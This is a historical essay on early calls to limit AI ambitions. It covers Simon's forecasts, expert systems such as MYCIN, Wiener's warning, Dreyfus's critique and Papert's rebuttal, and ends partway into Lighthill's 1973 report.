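# Earlier calls to limit AI's ambitions, from Weizenbaum to the critics of the 1980s

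## What AI researchers promised, and four kinds of objection

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to get machines to do things that require intelligence when people do them. The field took shape in the United States in the mid-1950s, and its founders made large promises. Between 1965 and about 1990, a number of philosophers, computer scientists, trade unionists and designers responded that AI research should have more modest goals, or different ones. They did not form a movement, and they often disagreed about what was wrong. Their arguments are topical again because some people now want developers to give up artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that could match people across most kinds of mental work, and build systems for defined tasks instead. The earlier critics did not have the term AGI, but they were arguing about much the same ambition.

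AI researchers had that ambition from the start. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for two months and ten people to work from the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...". They wanted machines that would use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer.

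### Heuristics, rules and expert systems

Symbolic AI was the dominant approach until the late 1980s. A symbolic program stores facts as symbols, such as words or logical expressions, and manipulates them using explicit rules that a person can read. The leading theorists of symbolic AI were Allen Newell, of the RAND Corporation (a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force), and Herbert Simon, of the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. In their lecture for the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, Newell and Simon (1976) held that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence.

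Most interesting problems have too many possible answers for a computer to check them all, so symbolic programs rely on heuristics, which are rules of thumb that usually help and sometimes fail. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of a Stanford book on a medical program, illustrates this with a three-dial safe. Trying every combination is an algorithm, slow but certain to work, while listening for the tumblers to drop is a heuristic. Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver used a heuristic meant to work almost anywhere. It compared the present situation with the goal, picked out a difference, and looked for a step that would reduce it. According to National Academies Press' *Allen Newell*, the program set the pattern for AI research for almost a decade.

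In the mid-1960s Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford and a former student of Simon's, tried something less general. He and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg began DENDRAL, a program that used specialized knowledge of chemistry to work out the structure of organic molecules. Its power came from that knowledge. This line of work led to the expert system, a symbolic program that applies rules collected from human specialists in one field. Its two main parts are a knowledge base, which holds the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them.

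MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, had about 500 rules. van Melle, in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, prints rule 36 both as program code and in English. In slightly plainer words it runs:

> IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory dye test), and it is rod-shaped, and it is anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), THEN there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

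The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). MYCIN multiplies it by the certainty of the least certain of the three conditions. If the doctor is certain of the stain and the shape but only 0.8 sure about the oxygen, the conclusion has a certainty of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

MYCIN applied its rules backward, starting from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and retrieving every rule relevant to it. If a rule depended on an unknown value, finding that value became a new goal. The program asked the doctor only when its rules could not supply the value, and if the doctor did not know either, it ignored the rule that needed it. When a doctor typed WHY, the program displayed the rule it was using, in English.

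The method let a specialist read any line and dispute it, but the program knew only what people had written into it.

### The forecasts of 1957

On November 14, 1957 Simon addressed the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He spoke for Newell as well, and Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, put the speech into print early the next year. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces the forecasts. Within ten years, Simon told his audience:

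- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
- a digital computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem";
- a digital computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would take the form "of computer programs, or of qualitative statements" about such programs.

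The deadline for all four forecasts was therefore late 1967. None had come true by then, and the chess forecast took another thirty years. Simon's most sweeping claim had no deadline. He told the banquet audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed, and that "in a visible future" the problems they could handle would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

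His evidence was thin, as he admitted. He could point to a program that learned to tell two letters apart, one that proved theorems in logic, one that played checkers fairly well, a machine at the University of Illinois that composed in the manner of Palestrina, and a program that designed small electric motors. Most of these problems had clear rules and a clear test of success. Simon thought heuristic programs would soon also handle problems that lacked them, such as drafting a company's sick-leave policy or judging a school system. Much of the later dispute was about the step from the first kind of problem to the second. *Letter to the Editor—On "Heuristic Problem Solving," by Simon and Newell*, a mocking reply that appeared within months, recommended to aspiring prophets a Principle of Optimism, "Never make negative predictions."

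### Why build them, and who paid

The case for the research did not depend on the forecasts. Newell wanted above all to understand the mind. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) said that a theory of problem solving should predict how a person will perform on a given task and name the processes and mechanisms involved. A program can meet that demand in a way that prose cannot, because a program with a missing step does not run, while an author may never notice a gap in a verbal theory. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell pursued this aim from the autumn of 1955 to his last book in 1990, spending much of that time on the inflexibility of his own early models.

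In writing their first programs, Newell and his colleagues also invented list processing and other techniques that programmers now take for granted. John McCarthy, one of the Dartmouth proposers, noted in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) that expert systems were producing results companies would pay for.

McCarthy's review also makes a good case for leaving researchers free. Some goals, such as giving machines common sense, need fundamental discoveries, which nobody can schedule. The Apollo program's managers could cut whatever lay outside their plan because they could foresee every step. In AI, he thought, such cuts would be disastrous because no one knows which research will turn out to matter, so funders should choose among proposals that researchers make themselves. McCarthy was answering colleagues who wanted a crash program, but his argument applies equally to anyone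 who would rule out lines of research in advance. RAND's *A Computer and Its Man*, a review of the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book, attributes that wish to Weizenbaum. McCarthy's argument does not address which finished machines people ought to use.

The crash program was a response to Japan's ten-year Fifth Generation project. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry and Japan's big electronics firms opened an institute called ICOT to run the project. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about forty engineers, all under 35, from computer companies for three years at a time. They were to design highly parallel machines for logic programming, a style in which the programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer derives what follows. In effect, the project would build the expert system's way of reasoning into hardware.

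In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck argued that knowledge-based programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that America was in deep trouble unless it organized a response. *Computers that think in Japanese?*, a newspaper article from May 1984, describes their remedy as a national drive on the scale of the space program. The argument from competition is hard to answer on its own terms because it depends only on the claim that a rival will build AI anyway, whether or not AI is a good thing.

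It does require the rival to succeed, however, and McCarthy had doubts about that. On a visit to ICOT he asked who was working on common sense and was told "no-one". Weizenbaum, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in October 1983. He expected good hardware but little real judgment or understanding, and complained that Feigenbaum and McCorduck promised reasons other than defense for an American project and then gave none. They replied in a joking open letter, part of an exchange with Weizenbaum that December. Its one serious point was that much of the world's wickedness also depends on reading and writing.

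Defense came up so often because the Defense Department was paying for research. By Weizenbaum's estimate, its research agency, DARPA (at times called ARPA), had spent about $500 million on computer research. Even medical work drew on this money. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) lists an ARPA contract for MYCIN beside grants from health agencies. Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought the agency had spent public money on research that would benefit everyone. They also quoted a Pentagon official who offered to pay for an American Fifth Generation if someone could think of a good defense application. In 1983 DARPA began Strategic Computing, a ten-year effort to build machine intelligence for military use. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell its history in *Strategic Computing*. In Britain the money came from a civilian body, the Science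 Research Council, which McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* calls the main funder of university science there.

### Wiener's warning

Norbert Wiener, an early critic, agreed with the builders about what machines could do and was alarmed for that reason. He was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in. Checkers programs that learned from past games could beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play.

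Wiener argued that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing. To correct it, they must be able to intervene and must know in time that they should. He compared not knowing in time to ataxia, in which a patient with sound muscles falls over because he can't sense where his limbs are. If people can't step in once the machine is running, they had better be sure that the goal they gave it is "the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory set to maximum output that bankrupts its owner with unsold bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points even though its own country is destroyed.

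Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal that year, defending the view that Wiener had rejected. Wiener had asked scientists to imagine where full use of the new machines might lead, and had denied that faster was always better, but he had not asked anyone to stop.

### Four objections

The critics who came after Wiener made four different complaints, which both they and their opponents often ran together.

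The *capability objection* is the claim that machines cannot do what their builders promise. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made it in a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that human understanding is not rule-following. The applied mathematician James Lighthill was similarly pessimistic about general-purpose robots in *Artificial Intelligence*, his 1973 survey for the Science Research Council. A machine that performs a task refutes this objection, at least for that task.

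The *delegation objection* is the claim that some tasks ought not to be given to machines even if machines can do them. Its main proponent was Weizenbaum, in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). No demonstration of skill can refute it, because it doesn't depend on machines lacking the skill.

The *reliability objection* is that nobody can trust complex software where failure would be catastrophic and realistic testing is impossible. The software engineer David Parnas argued this in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile defense program that President Reagan had announced in March 1983. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an American association that began in 1981, made the same argument. The objection applies to software in general, whether or not it uses AI. It differs from the problem in Wiener's bottle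 factory, where the program works perfectly but has the wrong goal.

The *design-choice objection* is that technology can be designed in several ways, and that designing it to replace or control workers is the wrong choice. The engineer Mike Cooley and his fellow trade unionists at Lucas Aerospace in Britain held this view, and in 1976 they published a plan for products of their own choosing. The American historian David Noble argued for it from the history of machine tools in *Forces of Production* (1984). In Norway, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard worked with the metalworkers' union in the early 1970s to give its members a say over new systems. To answer this objection, a builder would have to show that the alternatives do not exist or work worse.

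A critic can make one of these objections and reject another. McCarthy, reviewing Weizenbaum's book, took him to be claiming both that computers cannot reason as powerfully as people and that there are things they should not do. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (April 1976), Weizenbaum accepted the second claim but rejected the first, quoting his own statement that he saw no way to bound the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He did think that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human intelligence in some human affairs, and in 1983 he called Simon and Newell's ambition absurd. But he opposed computer psychotherapy even if it "cured" people, because he feared it would teach patients to regard themselves as objects.

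Parnas's objection shows the same independence. He had worked on military software for years and accepted defense work in general, but he objected to a system that nobody could test under real conditions. Cooley and Noble did not need to deny that a machine could replace a skilled machinist, since they were asking who had decided that it should. Dreyfus's argument, by itself, gives no reason to withhold a task from a machine that turns out to do it well.

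### Main texts and events, 1957 to 1993

| Date | Text or event | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| November 14, 1957 | Simon delivers the forecasts in Pittsburgh | Builders' promises |
| May 6, 1960 | Wiener's essay appears in *Science* | Control of fast machines |
| 1965 | Dreyfus writes *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND | Capability |
| Early 1970s | Nygaard works with the Norwegian metalworkers' union | Design choice |
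| 1973 | Lighthill's survey appears; he debates McCarthy and others for BBC television | Capability |
| 1976 | Lucas Aerospace trade unionists publish their plan | Design choice |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum publishes *Computer Power and Human Reason* and answers McCarthy | Delegation |
| 1981 | CPSR begins | Reliability |
| 1982 | ICOT opens in Japan | Competition |
| March 1983 | Reagan announces SDI | Reliability |
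| 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck publish *The Fifth Generation*; DARPA begins Strategic Computing | Competition, military funding |
| 1984 | Noble publishes *Forces of Production* | Design choice |
| 1985 | Parnas resigns from the SDI panel | Reliability |
| 1992 | The Fifth Generation project reaches the end of its ten-year plan | Competition |
| 1993 | Strategic Computing ends | Military funding |

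## Dreyfus: human understanding is not rule-following

Hubert Dreyfus had the most complete argument of the critics who doubted that machines could do what their builders promised. RAND, where his brother Stuart worked with computers, hired him as a consultant in 1964 to assess the research of Newell and Simon. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), attacked that research at length. He extended it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), which he republished with a new introduction as *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992).

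Dreyfus held that people do not understand the world by applying rules to facts, so a machine that can only apply rules to facts will fail at much of what people do without effort. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and chemistry, and he saw no reason in principle why somebody could not build an intelligent creature from parts sufficiently like ours, but he doubted that anyone could do it by programming a digital computer.

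### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus reviewed the four main fields of AI research and found much the same pattern in each, with quick success on simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulties.

Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs did worse. A program at Los Alamos played legal but poor chess on a reduced board in 1956, and nine years later programs played equally poor chess on a full one. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard work on logic in 1957. The logician Hao Wang later proved all 52 in under five minutes, using a program with no heuristics. Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver went on to puzzles such as ferrying missionaries and cannibals across a river, but Newell gave it up in 1967.

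Translation received the most money. Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist at Harvard, produced a mechanical dictionary in 1954, and over the next ten years five US government agencies spent about $20 million on translation. Dreyfus reported that in 1966 a National Academy of Sciences committee found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Pattern-recognition programs could read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters, but a programmer usually had to specify which features to look for.

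Dreyfus thought that AI researchers were taking the wrong approach altogether. By their measure, he wrote, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. He compared them to alchemists, who had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. Slow progress alone was weak evidence for this, since hard problems also take a long time to solve. He had to find something that people do in each field and programs do not.

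### What people did that the programs did not

Newell and Simon recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and Dreyfus used the transcripts to argue against them. One chess player first remarks that an enemy rook is undefended, and only then works through possible moves. Dreyfus called the first step "zeroing in" and the second "counting out". The player could hardly have found the rook by checking every possibility, since Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board stayed on the fringe of the player's consciousness and made one area look interesting.

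Simon supposed that the player had searched unconsciously. If that search was fast and reliable, Dreyfus asked, why did the player break it off at the rook and start calculating slowly and awkwardly? And if it was unreliable, why would a slower version of the same process help?

In problem solving, Dreyfus found that people had done the thinking for the programs in advance. Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a program that could plan a proof in logic before working out the details. They sorted their twelve rules of logic into eight "essential" ones, which change an expression a great deal, and four "inessential" ones, and the program planned with only the essential rules. But the sorting was the part that took insight, and the researchers did it themselves.

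Language requires a tolerance for ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, for whom a mile away may be near enough. The listener interprets the phrase only as precisely as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that recognizing patterns draws on all these abilities. Someone can recognize an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne because it resembles a typical one, without having a list of features that every Cézanne shares.

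### "The box was in the pen"

Dreyfus relied on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on translation himself, for his discussion of the problem. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) imagined a story about a boy, John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen."

*Pen* can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into most languages has to choose. Grammar doesn't help, because the sentence has the same structure either way. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle such cases by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for human readers because they already know that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A machine could store the whole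 book and still lack this knowledge, because the book might not state it.

A program also can't simply pick the meaning that usually goes with the neighboring words. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words. A program that chooses the writing instrument because *inkstand* is nearby reads the first sentence correctly but misreads the second, where *pen* means an enclosure.

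Bar-Hillel's colleagues always proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He said this would require a "universal encyclopedia" and dismissed the idea as "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them, and nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the right inference at the right moment.

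That was true in 1960, but it shows only that no existing program could choose the right meaning, while he wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could. His practical advice was sounder. Sponsors were holding out for perfect automatic translation and so were not setting up centers that would combine machines with human editors, although people already knew how to do that. His advice was an early call for AI researchers to aim lower and produce something useful.

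Marvin Minsky, a leader of AI research at MIT, proposed giving the program enough common-sense geometry to treat a box inside a fountain pen as unlikely. Dreyfus replied that if someone whispers "The box is in the pen" in a James Bond movie, "pen" may well mean a fountain pen. Boxes and pens are still their usual sizes, but the situation changes how much those sizes matter. A program with these facts would still have to determine which situation it was in.

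### Four assumptions

In 1965 Dreyfus attacked the assumption that all thinking breaks down into simple, definite steps. By 1972 he had divided it into four assumptions. He thought AI researchers took these for granted and so saw every failure as a temporary setback.

The *biological assumption* is that the brain, usually at the level of its neurons, works with something like on/off switches. Neurons do fire in all-or-nothing bursts, but Dreyfus pointed out that these bursts might not work as symbols. If a neuron's message is in how fast it fires, the brain is using a continuous quantity and is an analog device, like a slide rule. Walter Rosenblith, who pioneered the use of computers in neuropsychology, wrote in 1966 that researchers no longer considered relays an adequate model of neurons.

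The *psychological assumption* is that the mind follows a program, whether or not the person notices. Dreyfus asked what program someone would follow to pick out a red square from a set of colored shapes. One instruction might be to count the sides and check that there are four. The person would then need an instruction for recognizing a side, perhaps by taking random points and checking that they fall on a straight line. But nobody looking at a square sees points. Dreyfus also asked what instruction would tell someone how to distinguish red from blue.

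Newell and Simon did have evidence, since they compared their program's steps with what people said while solving the same problems. But the program matched only one person at a time, after adjustments, and a case they presented as a success still had five exceptions. Dreyfus complained that they excused the exceptions because the programs had convinced them that the mind was a program. That criticism still seems fair.

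The *epistemological assumption* is more modest and harder to attack. It is that even if people do not follow rules, anything they do sensibly can be written as rules that a computer can use to do the same thing. Equations describe the orbits of planets, for example, though planets do not solve them. Similarly, cyclists stay upright by steering along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of their speed, though hardly any of them know this.

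Dreyfus accepted that such a formula describes what the cyclist achieves, but he denied that rules of this type could produce human behavior from moment to moment, especially in language. In his example, which also uses the word "pen," someone discussing promising authors says, "The idea is in the pen." Listeners find the phrase odd but understand it. A program with rules about which objects fit into which pens must either reject the sentence or guess. A programmer can add a rule for this kind of exception, but speakers can bend the new rule too.

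The *ontological assumption* is that the world consists of independent facts, so that somebody could in principle enter everything relevant into a computer item by item. Minsky estimated that ordinary good sense required about a hundred thousand facts and told doubters to multiply by ten. McCarthy wanted to express "I am at home" as a formal statement about a situation, which he defined as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus objected that a person can be at home while out in the backyard, and can stand inside a house without being at home because the furniture hasn't arrived. Being at home also involves owning or renting, which depends on law and custom, so no arrangement of matter corresponds to it.

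This objection succeeds against McCarthy's definition, but it doesn't show that a longer list, with facts about leases and furniture, would also fail. Dreyfus needed the regress argument for that.

### Why rules need more rules

If understanding consisted only of applying rules to facts, nobody would ever finish understanding a sentence. Every rule holds only in some circumstances. The rule that boxes do not go inside writing pens, for example, works in a nursery but fails in a spy film. Applying a rule therefore requires another rule to determine when it holds, and that rule has exceptions that require a further rule, and so on.

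Dreyfus took this argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Both sides agreed that the series must stop somewhere, since people do understand sentences. For Wittgenstein it stops where the people involved find the meaning obvious, given what they are doing. Dreyfus argued that a computer is not doing anything in that sense, so for a computer the series has to stop at data that need no interpretation, such as a hole in a punched card or a dot in a television image. The program of writing down human understanding as rules therefore depends on the ontological assumption, and it fails if human situations cannot be built up from context-free facts.

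The regress argument is weaker on its own than it may seem because, as Dreyfus admitted, a computer applies its lowest-level rules directly, without consulting others. The dispute is over whether anything built up from that level could pick out what is relevant. Dreyfus argued that it could not, partly from how understanding feels to the person doing it, and he conceded that people committed to the opposite view would not find that evidence conclusive.

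Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty with betting on horses. A bettor looks at the horse's age, the jockey and past results. Occasionally the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between the jockey and the owner. A machine that examined every such possibility would never place a bet, and one that ignored them all would sometimes lose to a well-informed person. He thought people avoid this choice because the possibilities stay in the background until one matters.

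### A body, a situation and needs

Dreyfus drew on the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty to explain how people can ignore nearly everything and still notice what matters. He held that people find the world already organized around what they can do, what they are doing and what they lack, rather than starting with neutral facts and then attaching meanings to them. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores later drew on Heidegger in their work on computer design.

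Dreyfus argued that recognizing a chair means understanding its relation to other objects and to human beings. This involves the shape of the human body, the custom of having furniture, and the fact that people get tired. Creatures that never bent or tired would have no reason to group a kitchen stool with a throne. He also thought that nobody could list these background facts separately, since each gets its meaning from the same human activities.

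The body contributes skills people can use without analyzing them, such as finding a comfortable way to sit. The situation determines which facts count, as in the James Bond example. Needs determine what is worth doing, but people often discover them late. A person may feel only that something is wrong, and learn what was needed by finding what relieves the feeling. If so, a programmer cannot enter the needs at the start and have the machine work out from them what is relevant.

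Dreyfus used this point against planning programs in 1965. A planning program has to separate essential steps from inessential ones, and which steps are essential depends on the goal. Either the programmer makes this distinction, as Newell, Shaw and Simon had done, or a higher program must make it, and that program then needs its own plan. Oettinger, who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, found it curious that a philosopher thought computers were limited more by lacking a body than by lacking a mind.

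### What could be programmed

Dreyfus did not think AI research worthless. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and expected computers to do well in two of them.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Prospects for a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context don't matter; people learn by repetition | Memorizing nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Good |
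| Nonformal | Depends on meaning and context that nobody spells out; people learn from examples | Everyday language, riddles, recognizing varied or distorted patterns | None |
| Simple formal | Exact rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Tic-tac-toe, checkers, simple logic, reading a typed page | Good |
| Complex formal | Exact rules, too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, go, difficult mathematical proofs | Limited; needs human judgment as well |

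Dreyfus thought researchers had wrongly treated these areas as points on one scale, so that success in logic looked like progress toward conversation. He wanted them to work on cooperation between people and machines. He thought a chess player who could spot an interesting position and then hand the calculation to a machine would be formidable, and that a translator could use a mechanical dictionary. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had championed such partnerships, tried to defend this conclusion at a RAND meeting, but the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert objected "vehemently against crediting Dreyfus with any good".

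### Papert, Mac Hack and the charge of impatience

Papert began his 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, by mocking a 1967 paper in which Dreyfus had doubted that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. He spent much of the memo on accuracy, saying that Dreyfus misdescribed the chess programs and overlooked translation research close to his own office. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, quote Papert's complaint that Dreyfus expected every project to yield an intelligent machine, which Papert compared to grading aerodynamics researchers on whether they could fly.

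Papert also accused Dreyfus of the Unthinkable Fallacy, which is to conclude that a procedure is impossible because one can't imagine how it would go. He distinguished a Turing Barrier, which is a proven limit on what any computer can do, from a Theory Barrier, which only reflects what people don't yet understand. Dreyfus had no proof of a Turing Barrier. Stager and Martinez, who take Papert's side, give the example of face recognition, which looked permanently out of reach in 1965 but became possible once researchers had better methods and plenty of data.

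The criticism of Dreyfus is strongest on chess. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* calls his explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a "muddle". Both games have exact rules and a finite number of positions, and Dreyfus himself said that simple and complex formal systems differed in degree, and that this became a difference in kind only in practice. Faster computers and better programs can therefore shift the line between the two.

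Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 he played Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and lost. Dreyfus replied that he was a "rank amateur", that the program was at best a class C amateur, and that it had lost every tournament game it had played in the past two years. This was a reasonable reply, and losing one game didn't refute his philosophy. But he also said that the stagnation was just what one would expect from the limitations of digital computers, which turned a description of current programs into a forecast. Chess programs later beat the best human players. Their victories show that a machine can win without zeroing in as a human master does, though not that human masters think by counting out.

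Another reply started from a premise Dreyfus accepted, that a digital computer can in principle simulate the brain if the brain obeys physical laws. A computer could therefore in principle do whatever a brain does. Dreyfus answered that such a computer would be processing information about chemistry, while the person is thinking about chess. That is a good answer to Simon, who wanted a theory of thought, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a machine that plays chess well.

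He also argued that the simulation might be physically impossible, citing Hans Bremermann's calculation that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram of its mass. The argument was weak because Bremermann was worried about searches that grow exponentially, and Dreyfus gave no estimate of how much computation a brain would require.

### How people become experts

In the 1980s Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus turned from what programs lacked to how people acquire skill. They first set out a five-stage account in a 1980 report for the US Air Force, and revised it in their book *Mind over Machine* (1986). Learning to drive shows how the 1986 version works:

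1. A novice follows rules that require no feel for the situation, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also responds to things that no rule defines exactly, such as the sound of a straining engine, after meeting enough examples.
3. A competent driver copes with the growing number of cues by choosing a goal, such as getting there quickly, and attending to what bears on it.
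4. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet curve, and then decides whether to brake.
5. An expert sees this and slows down, without deciding.

The Dreyfuses argued that beginners rely on rules and experts do not. They aimed this argument at expert systems such as MYCIN, whose builders collected rules by questioning specialists. If the Dreyfuses were right, specialists who are questioned fall back on the rules they learned as students, and a system that runs on those rules will be competent at best.

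They based this mainly on descriptions of what expertise is like, but they also reported an experiment. The chess master Julio Kaplan added up numbers that he heard at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. He more than held his own. Strong players evidently don't need much conscious calculation to find good moves. But the experiment can't rule out that they calculate unconsciously, as Simon had held. The account also doesn't cover a machine that learns from cases as the expert did, without anyone writing down the rules.

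### Computers, or one way of programming them?

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote that a digital machine by its nature cannot tolerate ambiguity. He thought only "computers of an entirely different sort" could do better. This confuses the machine with the program. A digital computer does handle only exact numbers, but those numbers do not have to stand for facts such as the size of a playpen. In a neural network they are mostly the strengths of connections between simple units. Training adjusts them, and no single number has to represent anything about the world.

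Dreyfus partly saw this in 1972. He noted that the brain might be like a huge array of randomly connected neurons, and that a programmer could simulate such an array on a digital computer. He added that the simulation would not be a heuristic program, which was what Simon and Minsky meant by AI. His arguments about rules are therefore strong against symbolic AI, but they don't apply to every program that a digital computer can run. Stager and Martinez also say that whatever validity the critique had concerned the symbolic approach.

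By the late 1980s neural networks were popular again, and the brothers welcomed them. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* described two opposed visions from the early 1950s, one of computers as manipulators of symbols and the other of computers as models of the brain. Networks learned from examples without anyone supplying a theory of the subject, much as the Dreyfuses thought people did. But the brothers pointed out that any new case resembles past cases in countless ways, and a network has to pick the resemblance that people would find appropriate. To do that from its own experience, they thought, it might need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body.

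Dreyfus illustrated the difficulty in 1992 with a story, probably a legend, about a network that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did well until its trainers showed it new photographs. They then found that it had learned to detect shadows.

The tank story shows that a network can generalize in the wrong way, but not that only a body could prevent this, since more varied photographs might have worked too. Dreyfus's later argument is narrower than his 1965 one. He no longer said that digital computers cannot get beyond explicit rules, only that a system without human needs and a human body is unlikely to find the same things relevant as people do. Language models, which are neural networks trained largely on text, have neither, so they are a direct test of this claim.

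## Lighthill's 1973 report: specialized systems instead of general-purpose robots

Dreyfus wanted AI researchers to change course because he thought they misunderstood the mind. James Lighthill came to a similar view by looking at their results. He argued that after 25 years of work, programs did well when they were limited to one field and given extensive knowledge of it, while general-purpose programs did badly. He therefore expected specialized systems to succeed and the search for general ones to decline.

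Lighthill was an authority on fluid dynamics and a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and British researchers wanted an expensive American computer, the PDP-10, which most of their US colleagues used. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an opinion from outside the field. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, finished in July 1972, and called his report a "highly personal view". The Council published it early in 1973 with comments from four other scientists. Chilton Computing's *Lighthill Report* reproduces the report and the comments in full.

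Lighthill was an outsider, but he was not neutral. The historian Jon Agar worked through Lighthill's papers and argues in *What is science for?* (2020) that the Council gave Lighthill direction before he began. Agar also finds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. That belief shaped how he divided the field.

### Categories A, B and C

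| Category | Aim | Examples | Lighthill's forecast for the next 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Advanced Automation | Replace people in specific tasks | Reading print, assembling products, working out chemical structures | Substantial progress in some areas, through closer ties with engineers and users |
| C: Computer-based research on the central nervous system | Explain how brains and minds work | Models of the visual cortex, memory and language | Substantial progress, through closer ties with psychology and neurobiology |
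| B: Building Robots, the "Bridge" | Mimic a range of human abilities, and so connect A with C | Hand-eye machines, chess programs, general problem solving | Growing disappointment, loss of prestige, then less money |

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job, so a chess program was a robot and an industrial packing machine was not. He thought that advanced automation (A) and computer-based research on the central nervous system (C) had clear aims and had produced some respectable work. But they had little in common, so AI was a single field only if building robots (B) connected them. He judged that it did not, and doubted "whether the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research" was valid.

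He held category A to a demanding standard: what ordinary engineering had achieved in the same period. An automatic landing system that Smith's Aviation built with conventional control technology landed large aircraft better than people did, and the Air Registration Board had certified it after requiring a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. AI had produced nothing comparable. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, such as the ten digits, and handwriting recognition looked "completely out of reach".

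### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill traced many of these disappointments to one cause, the combinatorial explosion. If a program searching for a sequence of steps to solve a problem has *b* choices at each step, there are *b*ᵈ different sequences of *d* steps. The table shows how long a computer would take to check them all at a million sequences per second.

| Steps | Sequences with 10 choices per step | Time | Sequences with 2 choices per step | Time |
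|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds | 32 | Under 0.001 seconds |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | 32 years | 32,768 | 0.03 seconds |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years | 1,048,576 | 1 second |

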